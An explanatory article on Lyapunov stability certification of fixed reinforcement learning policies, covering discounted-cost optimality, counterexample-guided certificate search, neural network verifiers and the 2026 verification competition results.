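# Why reinforcement learning policies resist Lyapunov certification after training

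## What does a Lyapunov function prove, and what does reinforcement learning optimize?

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a chosen state. It assigns a number to each state, much as energy does for a swinging pendulum. If the number is zero at the chosen state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, the system must settle there. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a robot arm or an aircraft will return to its set point after a disturbance.

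Reinforcement learning is a newer way to obtain a controller. A computer tries actions in a simulator or on a real machine, scores the results, and adjusts a neural network to improve the score. Controllers trained this way can race drones and make four-legged robots walk, but training does not produce a proof of stability. An engineer can look for a Lyapunov function afterwards, without changing the controller, but that search often fails, even for controllers that perform well in simulation. The first reason is that the proof requires something different from what training rewards.

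### Stability of a closed loop

Take a system that moves in discrete steps. At each step it has a state x, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. The controller applies an action u, such as a motor torque, and the dynamics f produce the next state, x+ = f(x, u). In reinforcement learning the controller goes by the name of policy, written π, and a finished policy is simply a function from states to actions. Substituting it into the dynamics removes the action from the equation:

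x+ = f(x, π(x)) = F(x)

The function F describes the closed loop, meaning the system together with its policy. Stability is a property of F, not of the network alone. Replacing the motor changes F even if the network stays the same, so the old proof no longer applies.

The goal is the state the policy should reach and hold, by convention the origin, x = 0. Holding it requires F(0) = 0, which makes the goal a fixed point of the closed loop. Theoretical work often assumes this condition, as Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) do in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. The condition restricts a trained network because the network's output must be right at that exact point. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) note in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* that training does not enforce it.

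*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions of stability for a fixed point at the origin. The origin is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. A marble at rest on a flat table is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small displacement it stays near its old position without returning to it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl with friction is asymptotically stable, because it settles back to the bottom.

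The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. For a nonlinear system, it is often smaller than the whole state space, and sometimes it has to be. For policies that steer the orientation of a rigid body, Tariq and colleagues prove that a closed loop with an exponentially stable goal always has a second fixed point at another orientation. A body that starts exactly at that point stays there and never reaches the goal.

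### The conditions and why they suffice

A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop on a region around the goal if

V(0) = 0,
V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region.

For any number ρ, the states where V(x) ≤ ρ form a level set. If this set is closed and bounded and lies inside the region, trajectories that start in it never leave, because each state's successor has a lower value of V and is therefore also in the set. The level sets shrink toward the goal as ρ decreases, so the goal is stable.

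Convergence needs a further argument, which Bof and colleagues make by contradiction. Along a trajectory, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states with V(x) ≥ c, which is closed and bounded and excludes the goal. On this set the drop V(x) − V(F(x)) has a positive minimum, so V would lose at least that much at every step and eventually fall below c, which is impossible. So c = 0, and since V is zero only at the goal, the state converges to it.

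Discrete time adds a complication because the state jumps at each step and can land outside the area where the inequalities have been checked. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that proves inequalities about neural networks, deals with this by fixing a box around the goal. For every state in the box with V(x) < ρ, it requires that V fall by at least a set fraction and that the next state still lie in the box. If both conditions hold, all these states belong to the region of attraction. They form an inner estimate of that region, since many states outside the set may also converge.

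The simplest example is a closed loop that halves its state at every step, x+ = 0.5x, with V(x) = x². The next value of V is 0.25x², so the change in one step is

V(F(x)) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²

which is negative for every x except zero. Starting from 8, the state runs through 4, 2 and 1 while V runs through 64, 16, 4 and 1. The level set V ≤ 64 is the interval from −8 to 8, and one step maps it into the interval from −4 to 4. The inequality holds on the whole line, so the region of attraction is the whole line.

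Even here the margin becomes very small near the goal. In one step, V = x² drops by 0.75 at x = 1 but by only 0.00000075 at x = 0.001. The same happens with any continuous V, because V is close to zero near the goal and can decrease very little there, yet the inequality must stay strict. Li and colleagues add a small tolerance in their introductory example to handle the goal itself. Tariq and colleagues list the same effect among their difficulties, because the decrease over one step close to the goal is too small for a neural network to learn.

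The example is also easy because it is linear. For any linear closed loop x+ = Ax, a quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix A are below 1 in absolute value, and solving one matrix equation finds it. Nonlinear systems have no such general method, and a neural network inside F makes the system nonlinear in a way that nobody designed.

### What training optimizes

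Reinforcement learning needs a score. At each step the designer charges a cost c(x, u), for instance the squared distance to the goal plus a small penalty for effort. (Most of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Later costs count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks them step by step, so that the total cost of a trajectory is

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

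With γ = 0.99, a cost incurred 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its size, and one incurred 500 steps ahead for less than 1 percent. A policy's value function gives the total discounted cost from each starting state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the value of the next state. Many algorithms train a second network to approximate the value function, or a version of it that also takes the action as an input, and use it to judge which changes to the policy would lower the cost.

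*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) sums up a policy in a single number, its value averaged over starting states drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Training changes the network's parameters to improve that average. The policy gradient theorem, which gives the update, weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Common algorithms instead store past experience in a buffer and sample from it at random, so they weight each state by its share of the buffer. Under both schemes, a state that the system never visited has no direct weight, and the network's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

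Training also needs randomness, since an algorithm that always repeats its current best action never discovers a better one. In a typical setup, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the training program draws the action from that curve. Long and colleagues describe the usual practice after training, which is to keep only the most likely action and treat the policy as deterministic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced one of the most widely used algorithms, reported that acting on the mean generally gave a higher return than sampling in its experiments. The mean need not be the best action, however, because that algorithm also rewards the policy for staying random. The closed loop that an engineer wants to certify therefore differs slightly from the one that generated the training data.

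### An average against a condition at every state

Reinforcement learning optimizes average return, whereas a Lyapunov function has to satisfy a strict inequality at infinitely many states. A policy can therefore achieve a very high average return even if the inequality fails at some states.

A variant of the halving system halves its state until it is within 0.001 of the goal and then stays where it is. With cost x², discount factor 0.99 and starting state 1, the original system incurs a total discounted cost of 1.32890. The variant stops after ten steps, at about 0.00098, and incurs 1.32899. The difference is less than one part in ten thousand, far too small to stand out from ordinary variation between training runs. But the variant has no Lyapunov function, because every state within 0.001 of the goal is a fixed point, so V(F(x)) = V(x) there for any V. The goal is still stable, but not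 asymptotically stable. For most practical purposes the two systems are equally good, and weaker guarantees exist that would cover both, but only the original meets the classical conditions.

Rare failures far from the goal can also have little effect on the average cost. If one start in ten thousand leads to a failure with a cost of 100, the average rises by 0.01, which is under 1 percent in this example. Yet no Lyapunov function can certify a region that contains that start.

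Vernade and colleagues, who include researchers from both control theory and reinforcement learning, write that the reinforcement learning objective does not encode stability, so a designer who wants stability has to build it into the costs. They also see a cultural difference, with control theorists expecting a formal guarantee and reinforcement learning researchers judging a method by its benchmark results. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics.

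An average can still carry information about stability if it measures the decrease of a Lyapunov function. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the infinitely many conditions with a single inequality, which requires a Lyapunov-like function to decrease on average over the states that the policy visits. Under some assumptions about how those states are distributed, this inequality implies mean-square stability, though with finite data the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Ordinary training averages discounted cost instead, and Han and colleagues observe that finite-sample learning theory usually bounds that cost without addressing stability.

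### Proving stability after training or during it

One response is to make the proof part of the training. In joint training, an algorithm searches for a policy and a certificate V together. Wherever V fails to decrease, the algorithm can change either V or the policy. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this approach. In a more recent example, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the design of the networks guarantees that V is positive away from the goal. Certification after training, also called post hoc certification, holds the policy fixed and searches only for V.

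The second route, certifying a policy after training, has practical advantages. Joint training produces a controller and its certificate together, so it doesn't help someone who already has a trained policy. Tariq and colleagues point out that when certification is a separate step, any reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the policy, and engineers can repeat the analysis when the dynamics change. They consider a faulty actuator that scales its commands or pushes along slightly rotated axes. After measuring the fault, engineers can recompute the certified region for the same network without retraining it, and the result helps an operator decide whether to keep using the policy.

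When a policy is certified after training, only the Lyapunov function V can change. If the closed loop fails to converge from even one state in a region, no Lyapunov function can certify that region. Joint training could repair the policy at that state. After training, the engineer can only shrink the region to exclude the state, which does not help when the fault is at the goal itself, because every region must contain the goal.

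## How is a certificate sought when the policy cannot change?

Once the policy is fixed, the closed loop F is fixed too, and V is the only unknown. Most searches for V alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner fits a candidate V to sampled states, and the verifier then tries to prove the Lyapunov conditions for every state in a region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a state that violates the conditions, the learner adds that state to its data and fits V again. This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

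### The loop, step by step

The engineer first chooses a family of functions in which to look for V. Quadratic functions xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of adjustable numbers, are the simplest. Polynomials of higher degree and neural networks can take more shapes, which matters because the certified region is a level set of V. The level sets of a quadratic are ellipsoids, so a quadratic can certify only as much of a long, bent region of attraction as an ellipsoid can cover. Dawson and colleagues prefer networks to polynomials because they grow more slowly with the number of state variables. (The value function from training is another possible candidate.)

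The learner then needs transitions, meaning pairs of a state x and its successor F(x), which a simulator can supply for any state. It adjusts V to reduce a hinge loss, averaged over N sampled states:

L = (1/N) Σ max(0, V(F(xᵢ)) − V(xᵢ) + m)

A state adds nothing to the loss if V falls there by at least the margin m, and otherwise adds the shortfall. Many papers set m to zero, but then a constant V has zero loss, so something else must keep V positive away from the goal. Some methods add penalties to enforce this, and others choose V from a family of functions that are all zero at the goal and positive elsewhere.

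Zero loss means only that the learner found no violation at the sampled states. Dawson and colleagues call this statistical evidence of validity rather than a guarantee. The verifier therefore searches the whole region for a state where V(F(x)) ≥ V(x). It either proves that no such state exists, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit without an answer.

A small closed loop with two state variables shows how the exchange works:

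x₁+ = 0.5x₁ + x₂
x₂+ = 0.5x₂

With the closed loop fixed, the learner searches the family V = x₁² + px₂², using counterexamples to narrow the choice of p. It starts with p = 1. The state (0, 1) moves to (1, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 1.25. V falls at this state only if p exceeds 4/3, so the learner tries 1.5. Now V rises at (1, 1), from 2.5 to 2.625, and falls there only if p exceeds 5/3. With p = 2, the change in V in one step is −0.75x₁² + x₁x₂ − 0.5x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the goal, so the search ends with a proof.

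Fitting is easier in one respect when the policy is fixed, because F(x) is a known point at each sampled state and the decrease condition for a quadratic V is therefore linear in the entries of P. Dawson and colleagues describe an older method that uses this. It builds V from a fixed set of basis functions, finds P by linear programming, and adds a constraint for each counterexample. If the linear program has no solution, this shows only that the chosen basis is unsuitable. A failed attempt to fit a neural V does not show even that the network family is unsuitable, because gradient descent can get stuck when the family contains a better V.

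### A neural certificate for a given controller

*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) presents an early neural version of this approach. It takes the policy as given and represents V as the squared length of a network's output, V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x). Each layer of φ maps only zero to zero, so V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere for any parameters. Training therefore only has to make V decrease along trajectories.

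The algorithm starts from a small level set where it has already verified that V decreases. It samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates each one forward. States that enter the verified set count as safe, because convergence from there is already proved. The learner then reshapes V so that its level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, applying the hinge loss at the safe ones. New data come from simulation instead of a verifier's counterexamples, but the algorithm still alternates between fitting and checking.

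Richards and colleagues check V by evaluating its change on a grid of states. They also compute a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast that change can vary between neighboring states. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, a change below −Kτ at each grid point proves that V decreases at all the states between them.

This test always fails close to the goal, because the change in V approaches zero there. For the halving system with V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the change is −0.75x² and K is 1.5. With τ = 0.01, the test requires a change below −0.015, so it fails at every state within 0.14 of the goal. With a grid a hundred times finer, it still fails within 0.014 of the goal. Grids also become very large in higher dimensions. For example, a hundred points per axis make a trillion points in six dimensions.

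Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The certified set grew unevenly until it covered most of the true region of attraction, more than a quadratic or polynomial V certified, though the algorithm does not guarantee such growth. The policy was a linear quadratic regulator, a linear controller computed from a model of the pendulum rather than learned by reinforcement. Such a regulator stabilizes the linearized system by design, so a Lyapunov function was certain to exist near the upright position. They showed that a network can give V a useful shape, but did not test whether a policy trained for reward has a Lyapunov function.

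### What a verifier can conclude

Later work replaced the grid with four main kinds of verifier, which differ in the systems they accept and in what a failure means.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about real numbers has a solution. To check a Lyapunov function, engineers give the solver a formula describing a violation of the Lyapunov conditions, and if the formula has no solution, the conditions are proved. The solver dReal handles sines and other nonlinear functions by allowing a numerical tolerance δ. Its "no solution" results are exact, but when it reports a solution, it guarantees only that a version of the formula relaxed by δ has one, so the counterexample may be false. For the halving system with V = x² and δ = 0.001, every state within about 0.037 of the goal satisfies the relaxed formula, although V falls at all of them except the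 goal. Engineers therefore usually exclude a small neighborhood of the goal from the check, which weakens the result.

Mixed-integer programming treats ReLU networks exactly. A ReLU unit outputs y = max(0, z). If its input z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 describe the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

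The constraints force a unit's output y to equal its input z when a = 1, and to equal 0 when a = 0. If the dynamics, the policy and V are all piecewise affine (made of flat pieces), a solver can find the largest change in V over the whole region. Apart from rounding, the result is either a proof or a true counterexample. The problem is hard to solve because n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. An engineer whose system contains sines or products must first replace them with piecewise affine approximations and account for the error.

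Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the whole computation to get an upper limit on the violation over a box of states. If the limit rules out a violation, this one calculation proves the condition for every state in the box. If not, branch and bound splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter. The program alpha-beta-CROWN combines the two techniques and runs them on graphics processors. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous-time systems and reports that it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems it verified.

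Proving that V falls is also difficult near the goal. In the halving system, the change in V is 0.25x² − x². On a box from a to b, both positive, the simplest bound combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, which gives 0.25b² − a². For the box from 0.6 to 1, the bound is −0.11, which proves that V falls throughout the box. For the box from 0 to 1, it is +0.25, which proves nothing, even though V falls at every state in the box except the goal. The bound is negative only if b is less than twice a, so the boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from the goal, and no finite number of them reaches it. The linear bounds in modern tools are tighter, but they also fail on a box that touches the goal if they bound the two squares separately.

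Matrix inequalities avoid this problem by using quadratic expressions, which keep the same sign at every distance from the goal. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies them to a linear system with a fixed neural controller. The method replaces each activation function with a sector, the region between two lines that contains the function's graph. For a ReLU, the lines are y = 0 and y = z. A solver then looks for a quadratic V that decreases for every function in the sector. If it finds one, the closed loop converges exponentially from every starting state. Otherwise, the actual controller may still stabilize the system, because the inequality also covers many functions the network does not contain.

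The ReLU sector includes the function that is always zero, so a certificate of this kind must also hold when all the hidden units output zero. If the system is unstable without control, like an upright pendulum, and the controller has no direct linear connection from measurement to action, the test fails no matter how good the network is. The basic version of the theorem also requires a network without biases, so that the goal is a fixed point. Calafiore and El Ghaoui give a variant for biased networks, which certifies convergence to the closed loop's actual fixed point, which may not be the goal.

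### How good the tools are in 2026

An annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a Lyapunov problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools, most of them general-purpose programs also tested on image classifiers and aircraft collision avoidance. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third on points, with 2,679 solved. Ladner and colleagues conclude that bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors remains the best approach.

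The Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 instances specifies a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where the verifier must prove the Lyapunov condition or find a violation. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80, proving the condition in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. The time limits averaged under half a minute per instance. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved the condition in any instance, and no other tool solved any. The best verifiers can therefore check a neural certificate quickly, but good general-purpose tools may be unable to check one.

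These results are much weaker evidence about policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the benchmark's designers chose conditions that favor verification. They trained the policy and V together with a method that rewards tight bounds. They also replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network, which removed the sines and cosines. The competition report lists the combined network at only 275 parameters, while a reinforcement learning policy with six inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size, has about 68,000. A ring with c₁ above zero also leaves out the neighborhood of the goal, where the decrease is smallest. The benchmark includes V as well, so the tools did not have to find a certificate before checking it.

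To allow for rounding error, competitions before 2026 accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs meet the constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. That tolerance is large for a Lyapunov condition. In the halving system with V = x², V falls by less than 0.0001 at every state within about 0.012 of the goal. Verifiers also contain bugs. The organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN.

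### What fixing the policy takes away

With the policy fixed, the learner can respond to a counterexample only by changing V, whereas joint training could also change the action. Changing V is enough if the closed loop converges and the candidate merely has the wrong shape, as in the example with p, but not if the policy causes the violation. If the closed loop has a second fixed point x* inside the region, no V can decrease there, so the hinge loss at x* always equals the margin m. Its gradient with respect to V's parameters is zero, so adding more copies of x* to the data has no effect. A cycle between two states a and b also rules out a valid V, because V would have to be lower at b than at a and also lower at a than at b.

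A single counterexample usually doesn't show what caused it. A second fixed point is easy to recognize because the state doesn't move, and a short simulation reveals a short cycle. But when V rises at a state that does move, the cause may be a poor candidate, a trajectory that takes a detour before converging, or one that never converges. The learner adjusts V in all three cases, so it can spend many rounds on a region that no V can certify.

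Fixing the policy can also make a true certificate slow to verify. The benchmark's training method comes from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024). Shi and colleagues point out that training on individual counterexamples removes violations without tightening the verifier's bounds. For a drone controller that sees only partial measurements, an earlier jointly trained system took 8.9 hours to verify. Shi and colleagues trained the policy and V directly on the bounds, which cut the time to 0.8 hours and gave a certified region 164 times larger. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer can still train V for tight bounds, but the looseness caused by the fixed policy remains.

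Li and colleagues report that joint training, which can change the policy, also fails when it starts from a poor controller, because counterexamples accumulate faster than the algorithm can remove them. Their two-stage method first trains a controller that works for almost all starting states in the estimated region and only then uses counterexamples to refine it. It also builds the controller so that its action at the goal is exactly the one that holds the system there. Certification after training cannot add this property to a policy that lacks it.

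One advantage of a fixed policy is that, for a given decay rate, Calafiore and El Ghaoui's search for V is a convex problem, which a solver can handle reliably. Optimizing the controller and V together is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck before finding a solution. They therefore train the controller first, test it with the matrix inequality while it is fixed, and return it to training if the test fails.

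After Richards and colleagues, much of the field moved to joint training, which was also used for the drone controllers in the 2026 benchmark. Long and colleagues, and Tariq and colleagues, have since returned to certifying fixed policies, in their case ones trained by reinforcement learning.

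## Why does a discounted objective not require the state to converge?

A search for a certificate can fail even on a perfectly trained policy, because a policy can be exactly optimal for a discounted cost and still drive the state away from the goal. Discounting also means that small permanent errors add little to the total cost, so removing them improves the objective very little.

### An optimal policy that lets the state grow

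Take the system x+ = 2x + u, whose state doubles at every step without control, and charge x² + u² per step. Long and colleagues borrow this example from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The system is linear and the cost quadratic, so the optimal value function has the form Px² for some positive number P. The Bellman equation becomes

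Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the optimal action and the closed loop:

u = −2γP/(1 + γP) · x
x+ = 2/(1 + γP) · x

Putting this action back into the Bellman equation and dividing by x² leaves P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), which rearranges to

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

The left side is an upward parabola that equals −1 at P = 0, so the equation has exactly one positive root. The closed loop is stable if 2/(1 + γP) is below 1, which means P > 1/γ. At P = 1/γ, the left side equals 2/γ − 6. The root is greater than 1/γ exactly when this value is negative, so the loop is stable exactly when γ > 1/3.

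For γ = 0.3, P is about 2.84 and the closed-loop factor is about 1.08, so the state grows roughly tenfold every 30 steps. Yet the total discounted cost from x = 1 is only 2.84, because the cost at each step is multiplied by 1.17 while its discount weight is multiplied by 0.3.

Stable policies exist for this system, but their total cost is higher. For example, the policy u = −1.1x shrinks the state by 10 percent per step and has a total cost of 2.92, about 3 percent above the optimum. It requires extra effort immediately, while most of the benefit comes later, when discounting gives it little weight. Better training would therefore bring the policy closer to the unstable optimum, for which no Lyapunov function exists.

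### Why a growing state can have a finite cost

The same thing can happen in any linear system with a quadratic cost. Define a rescaled state z and action w by multiplying the state and action at step k by γ to the power k/2. The discounted cost of x and u is then the ordinary, undiscounted cost of z and w, and the discount factor moves into the dynamics:

z+ = √γ(Az + Bw)

A short derivation in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) implies that the optimal policy u = Kx for the discounted problem is also optimal for an undiscounted problem in which the state shrinks by an extra factor of √γ at every step.

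Under standard assumptions, solving that undiscounted problem guarantees that the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues) of √γ(A + BK) is below 1. But the real closed loop has the matrix A + BK, as *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes, and its spectral radius can be anywhere below 1/√γ. In the scalar example at γ = 0.3, the real factor is 1.08 and the rescaled factor is 0.59, so a state that grows by 8 percent per step counts in the objective as one that shrinks by 41 percent.

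For nonlinear systems, Granzotto (2019) similarly notes in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* that a finite discounted total cost implies only that γᵏcₖ goes to zero, where cₖ is the cost at step k. The cost cₖ may still go to infinity.

Reinforcement learning usually works with discount factors much closer to 1 than 0.3. At γ = 0.99 the scalar example has a factor of 0.39 and is comfortably stable. In general, a linear loop with a finite cost at γ = 0.99 can grow by at most about 0.5 percent per step. That sounds negligible, but many controllers act a hundred times per second. Consider a slower system with weaker control and more expensive effort:

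x+ = 1.004x + 0.01u, with cost x² + 100u²

With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives an optimal closed-loop factor of 1.0036, so the state doubles about every 193 steps, or every two seconds at 100 steps per second. This loop is stable only if γ exceeds about 0.996. The minimum discount factor for stability therefore depends on the system, the cost function and the length of a time step. Shortening the time step without changing γ discounts the future faster in real time.

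### Raising the discount factor can destroy stability

In the scalar example, stability appears at γ = 1/3 and persists for every larger value. De Brusse and colleagues show that this pattern is not general. Their example has two state variables:

x₁+ = −0.97x₁ + 2u
x₂+ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

The cost per step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². Without control, the eigenvalues are −0.97 and 0.97, so the system is stable. At γ = 0, future costs have no weight, so the optimal policy applies no control and the system stays stable. De Brusse and colleagues find that the optimal closed loop remains stable for γ below 0.02, is unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and is stable again above 0.12. In the unstable interval, the policy lowers the cost of the next step or two but makes the state grow afterward, because the discount gives almost no weight to the cost of that growth.

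De Brusse and colleagues mention that engineers commonly start with a small discount factor and raise it in stages. The example shows that a loop that is stable at one stage can be unstable at the next. However, the interval lies far below the discount factors ordinarily used in reinforcement learning, so the example provides little evidence about how often trained policies fail for this reason.

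### The price of a small permanent error

A loop can also miss the goal without diverging, like the variant of the halving system that stops just short of it and so has no Lyapunov function. Suppose a loop settles at a distance e from the goal and pays e² at every step from then on. The total is

e² + γe² + γ²e² + … = e²/(1 − γ)

If a constant error e is penalized by e² at every step, the discounted sum of the penalties is e²/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the sum would be infinite, and removing the error would be worth any finite effort. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the sum is only 0.25. If the state is a pendulum's angle from upright in radians, this error is about 3 degrees. A pendulum hanging straight down incurs a penalty of 9.87 in a single step, about forty times the discounted sum for keeping the 3-degree error forever.

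Random variation in returns can hide such a small difference. If the return has a standard deviation of 10 across episodes, the average over 1,600 episodes still has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the drop in return caused by the offset. The incentive to reduce the error also falls with the square of the error. Halving an error of 0.05 raises the return by about 0.19, but halving an error of 0.005 raises it by only 0.0019.

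An exact optimum would not contain the offset if the policy could remove it at no cost, but correction may add a cost of its own. Suppose static friction holds a robot arm 0.05 from its target, and breaking free would cost 0.3 in effort. Leaving the arm where it is costs 0.25, so the optimal policy leaves it there. Grüne and Krügel (2021) study this effect in general in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*. With discounting, several stable resting states with different costs can coexist, because the later savings at a lower-cost state may not outweigh the cost of moving there. Without discounting, if the system can travel between these states, moving to the lower-cost one always reduces the total cost in the long run.

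### When a discount factor near 1 is enough

However, Postoyan and colleagues prove that optimal policies are stable, in a slightly weakened sense, if γ is close enough to 1 and two conditions hold.

One condition is that the optimal value function satisfies V(x) ≤ α(|x|) for every discount factor, where α is a fixed increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means some sequence of actions must control the system at a finite total cost, which must be small for states near the goal.

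The other condition, detectability, concerns the cost. It requires a nonnegative function W, itself bounded by an increasing function of |x| that is zero at the goal, such that

W(f(x, u)) − W(x) ≤ −a(|x|) + χ(c(x, u))

Here a and χ are also increasing functions that start at zero. If the state is far from the goal and the step's cost is small, W must fall. Since W cannot fall below zero, the state cannot stay away from the goal forever while the cost remains negligible. When the cost grows with the distance from the goal, as x² + u² does, W = 0 satisfies the condition.

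The system x+ = 2x + u violates detectability if the cost is u² alone. Setting u = 0 then gives zero cost, so the optimal policy lets the state double at every step, even without discounting. Granzotto recalls that Rudolf Kalman, who solved the linear quadratic problem, warned engineers against assuming that optimal systems are always stable.

Detectability is sufficient but not always necessary. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) keeps the cost u² but requires the state to stay between −1 and 1. Doing nothing then breaks the constraint, and the optimal closed-loop factor becomes 1/(2γ), so the closed loop is stable for γ above 0.5.

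Postoyan and colleagues prove semiglobal practical stability under their two basic conditions. For any bounded set of starting states and any neighborhood of the goal, however small, the optimal policy brings every state in the set into the neighborhood if γ is close enough to 1. Convergence to the goal itself requires stronger assumptions. Linear systems with quadratic costs meet them under the usual stabilizability and detectability conditions, so their optimal closed loops are stable for γ near 1. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems with random disturbances and prove recurrence, which roughly means that the state keeps returning to a neighborhood of the goal.

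Gaitsgory and colleagues give an explicit bound in their 2016 paper. Suppose that the cost grows with the distance from the goal and that the optimal total cost from each state is at most C times the smallest possible cost of a single step there. The optimal loop is then asymptotically stable if

C < 1/(1 − γ)

The proof uses the optimal value function as the Lyapunov function. In the scalar example, C equals P, and the inequality holds for γ above 0.75. Long and colleagues report that the matrix inequalities of Postoyan and colleagues guarantee stability in this example only for γ above 0.809. The true threshold is 1/3, so a discount factor that fails these tests may still be large enough for stability.

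### Why the theorems do not cover trained policies

These results concern policies that attain the minimum in the Bellman equation at every state. A trained network only approximates that minimum. Gaitsgory and colleagues analyze such policies by allowing an error ε(x):

c(x, π(x)) + γV(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) + ε(x)

The theorem guarantees convergence to the goal if the policy's one-step error ε(x) is at most δV(x) at every state, where V is still the optimal value function and δ is a constant below 1/C − (1 − γ). For the scalar example at γ = 0.99, δ can be almost 0.23, which allows an error of up to 0.96 at x = 1 but only about 0.000001 at x = 0.001. If the error has a floor that remains positive at the goal, the theorem guarantees only practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighborhood of the goal whose size depends on the floor. Ordinary training does not force the error to vanish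 at the goal, just as it does not enforce F(0) = 0.

A good return is weaker evidence of convergence than a small error at every state. Grüne and Krügel consider a sequence of actions whose total discounted cost is within δ of the optimum. After k steps, the remaining actions can be up to δ/γᵏ from optimal, because discounting gives later costs less weight in the total. For γ = 0.99 and k = 500, that bound is about 152δ. They can therefore guarantee that near-optimal trajectories stay near the goal for most of a finite period, but not forever.

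Moving γ closer to 1 helps with stability but makes approximation harder. *Policy iteration* (2022) describes this conflict, in which the usual bounds on the distance from optimality go to infinity as γ approaches 1. Granzotto derives such a bound for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to an initial guess. If no step costs more than M, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). After 100 rounds, this bound is about 0.0003M for γ = 0.9 and about 37M for γ = 0.99. Granzotto notes that the 2017 stability result extends to near-optimal actions only if the error bound is the same for all discount factors, which this one is not. An engineer who raises γ until the theorem applies therefore cannot assume that the algorithm's error will stay the same.

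Algorithms that learn a value function can also converge to the wrong solution. In the scalar example with γ = 1, the equation for P has a negative root, about −0.24, which gives a closed-loop factor of 2.62. You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, prove that in linear systems the number of solutions to the Bellman equation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With six variables there are at least 924, and only one gives a stable loop. They show that value-based training can converge to unstable solutions, and they propose a network that can represent only positive value functions, which excludes the negative root in the scalar example.

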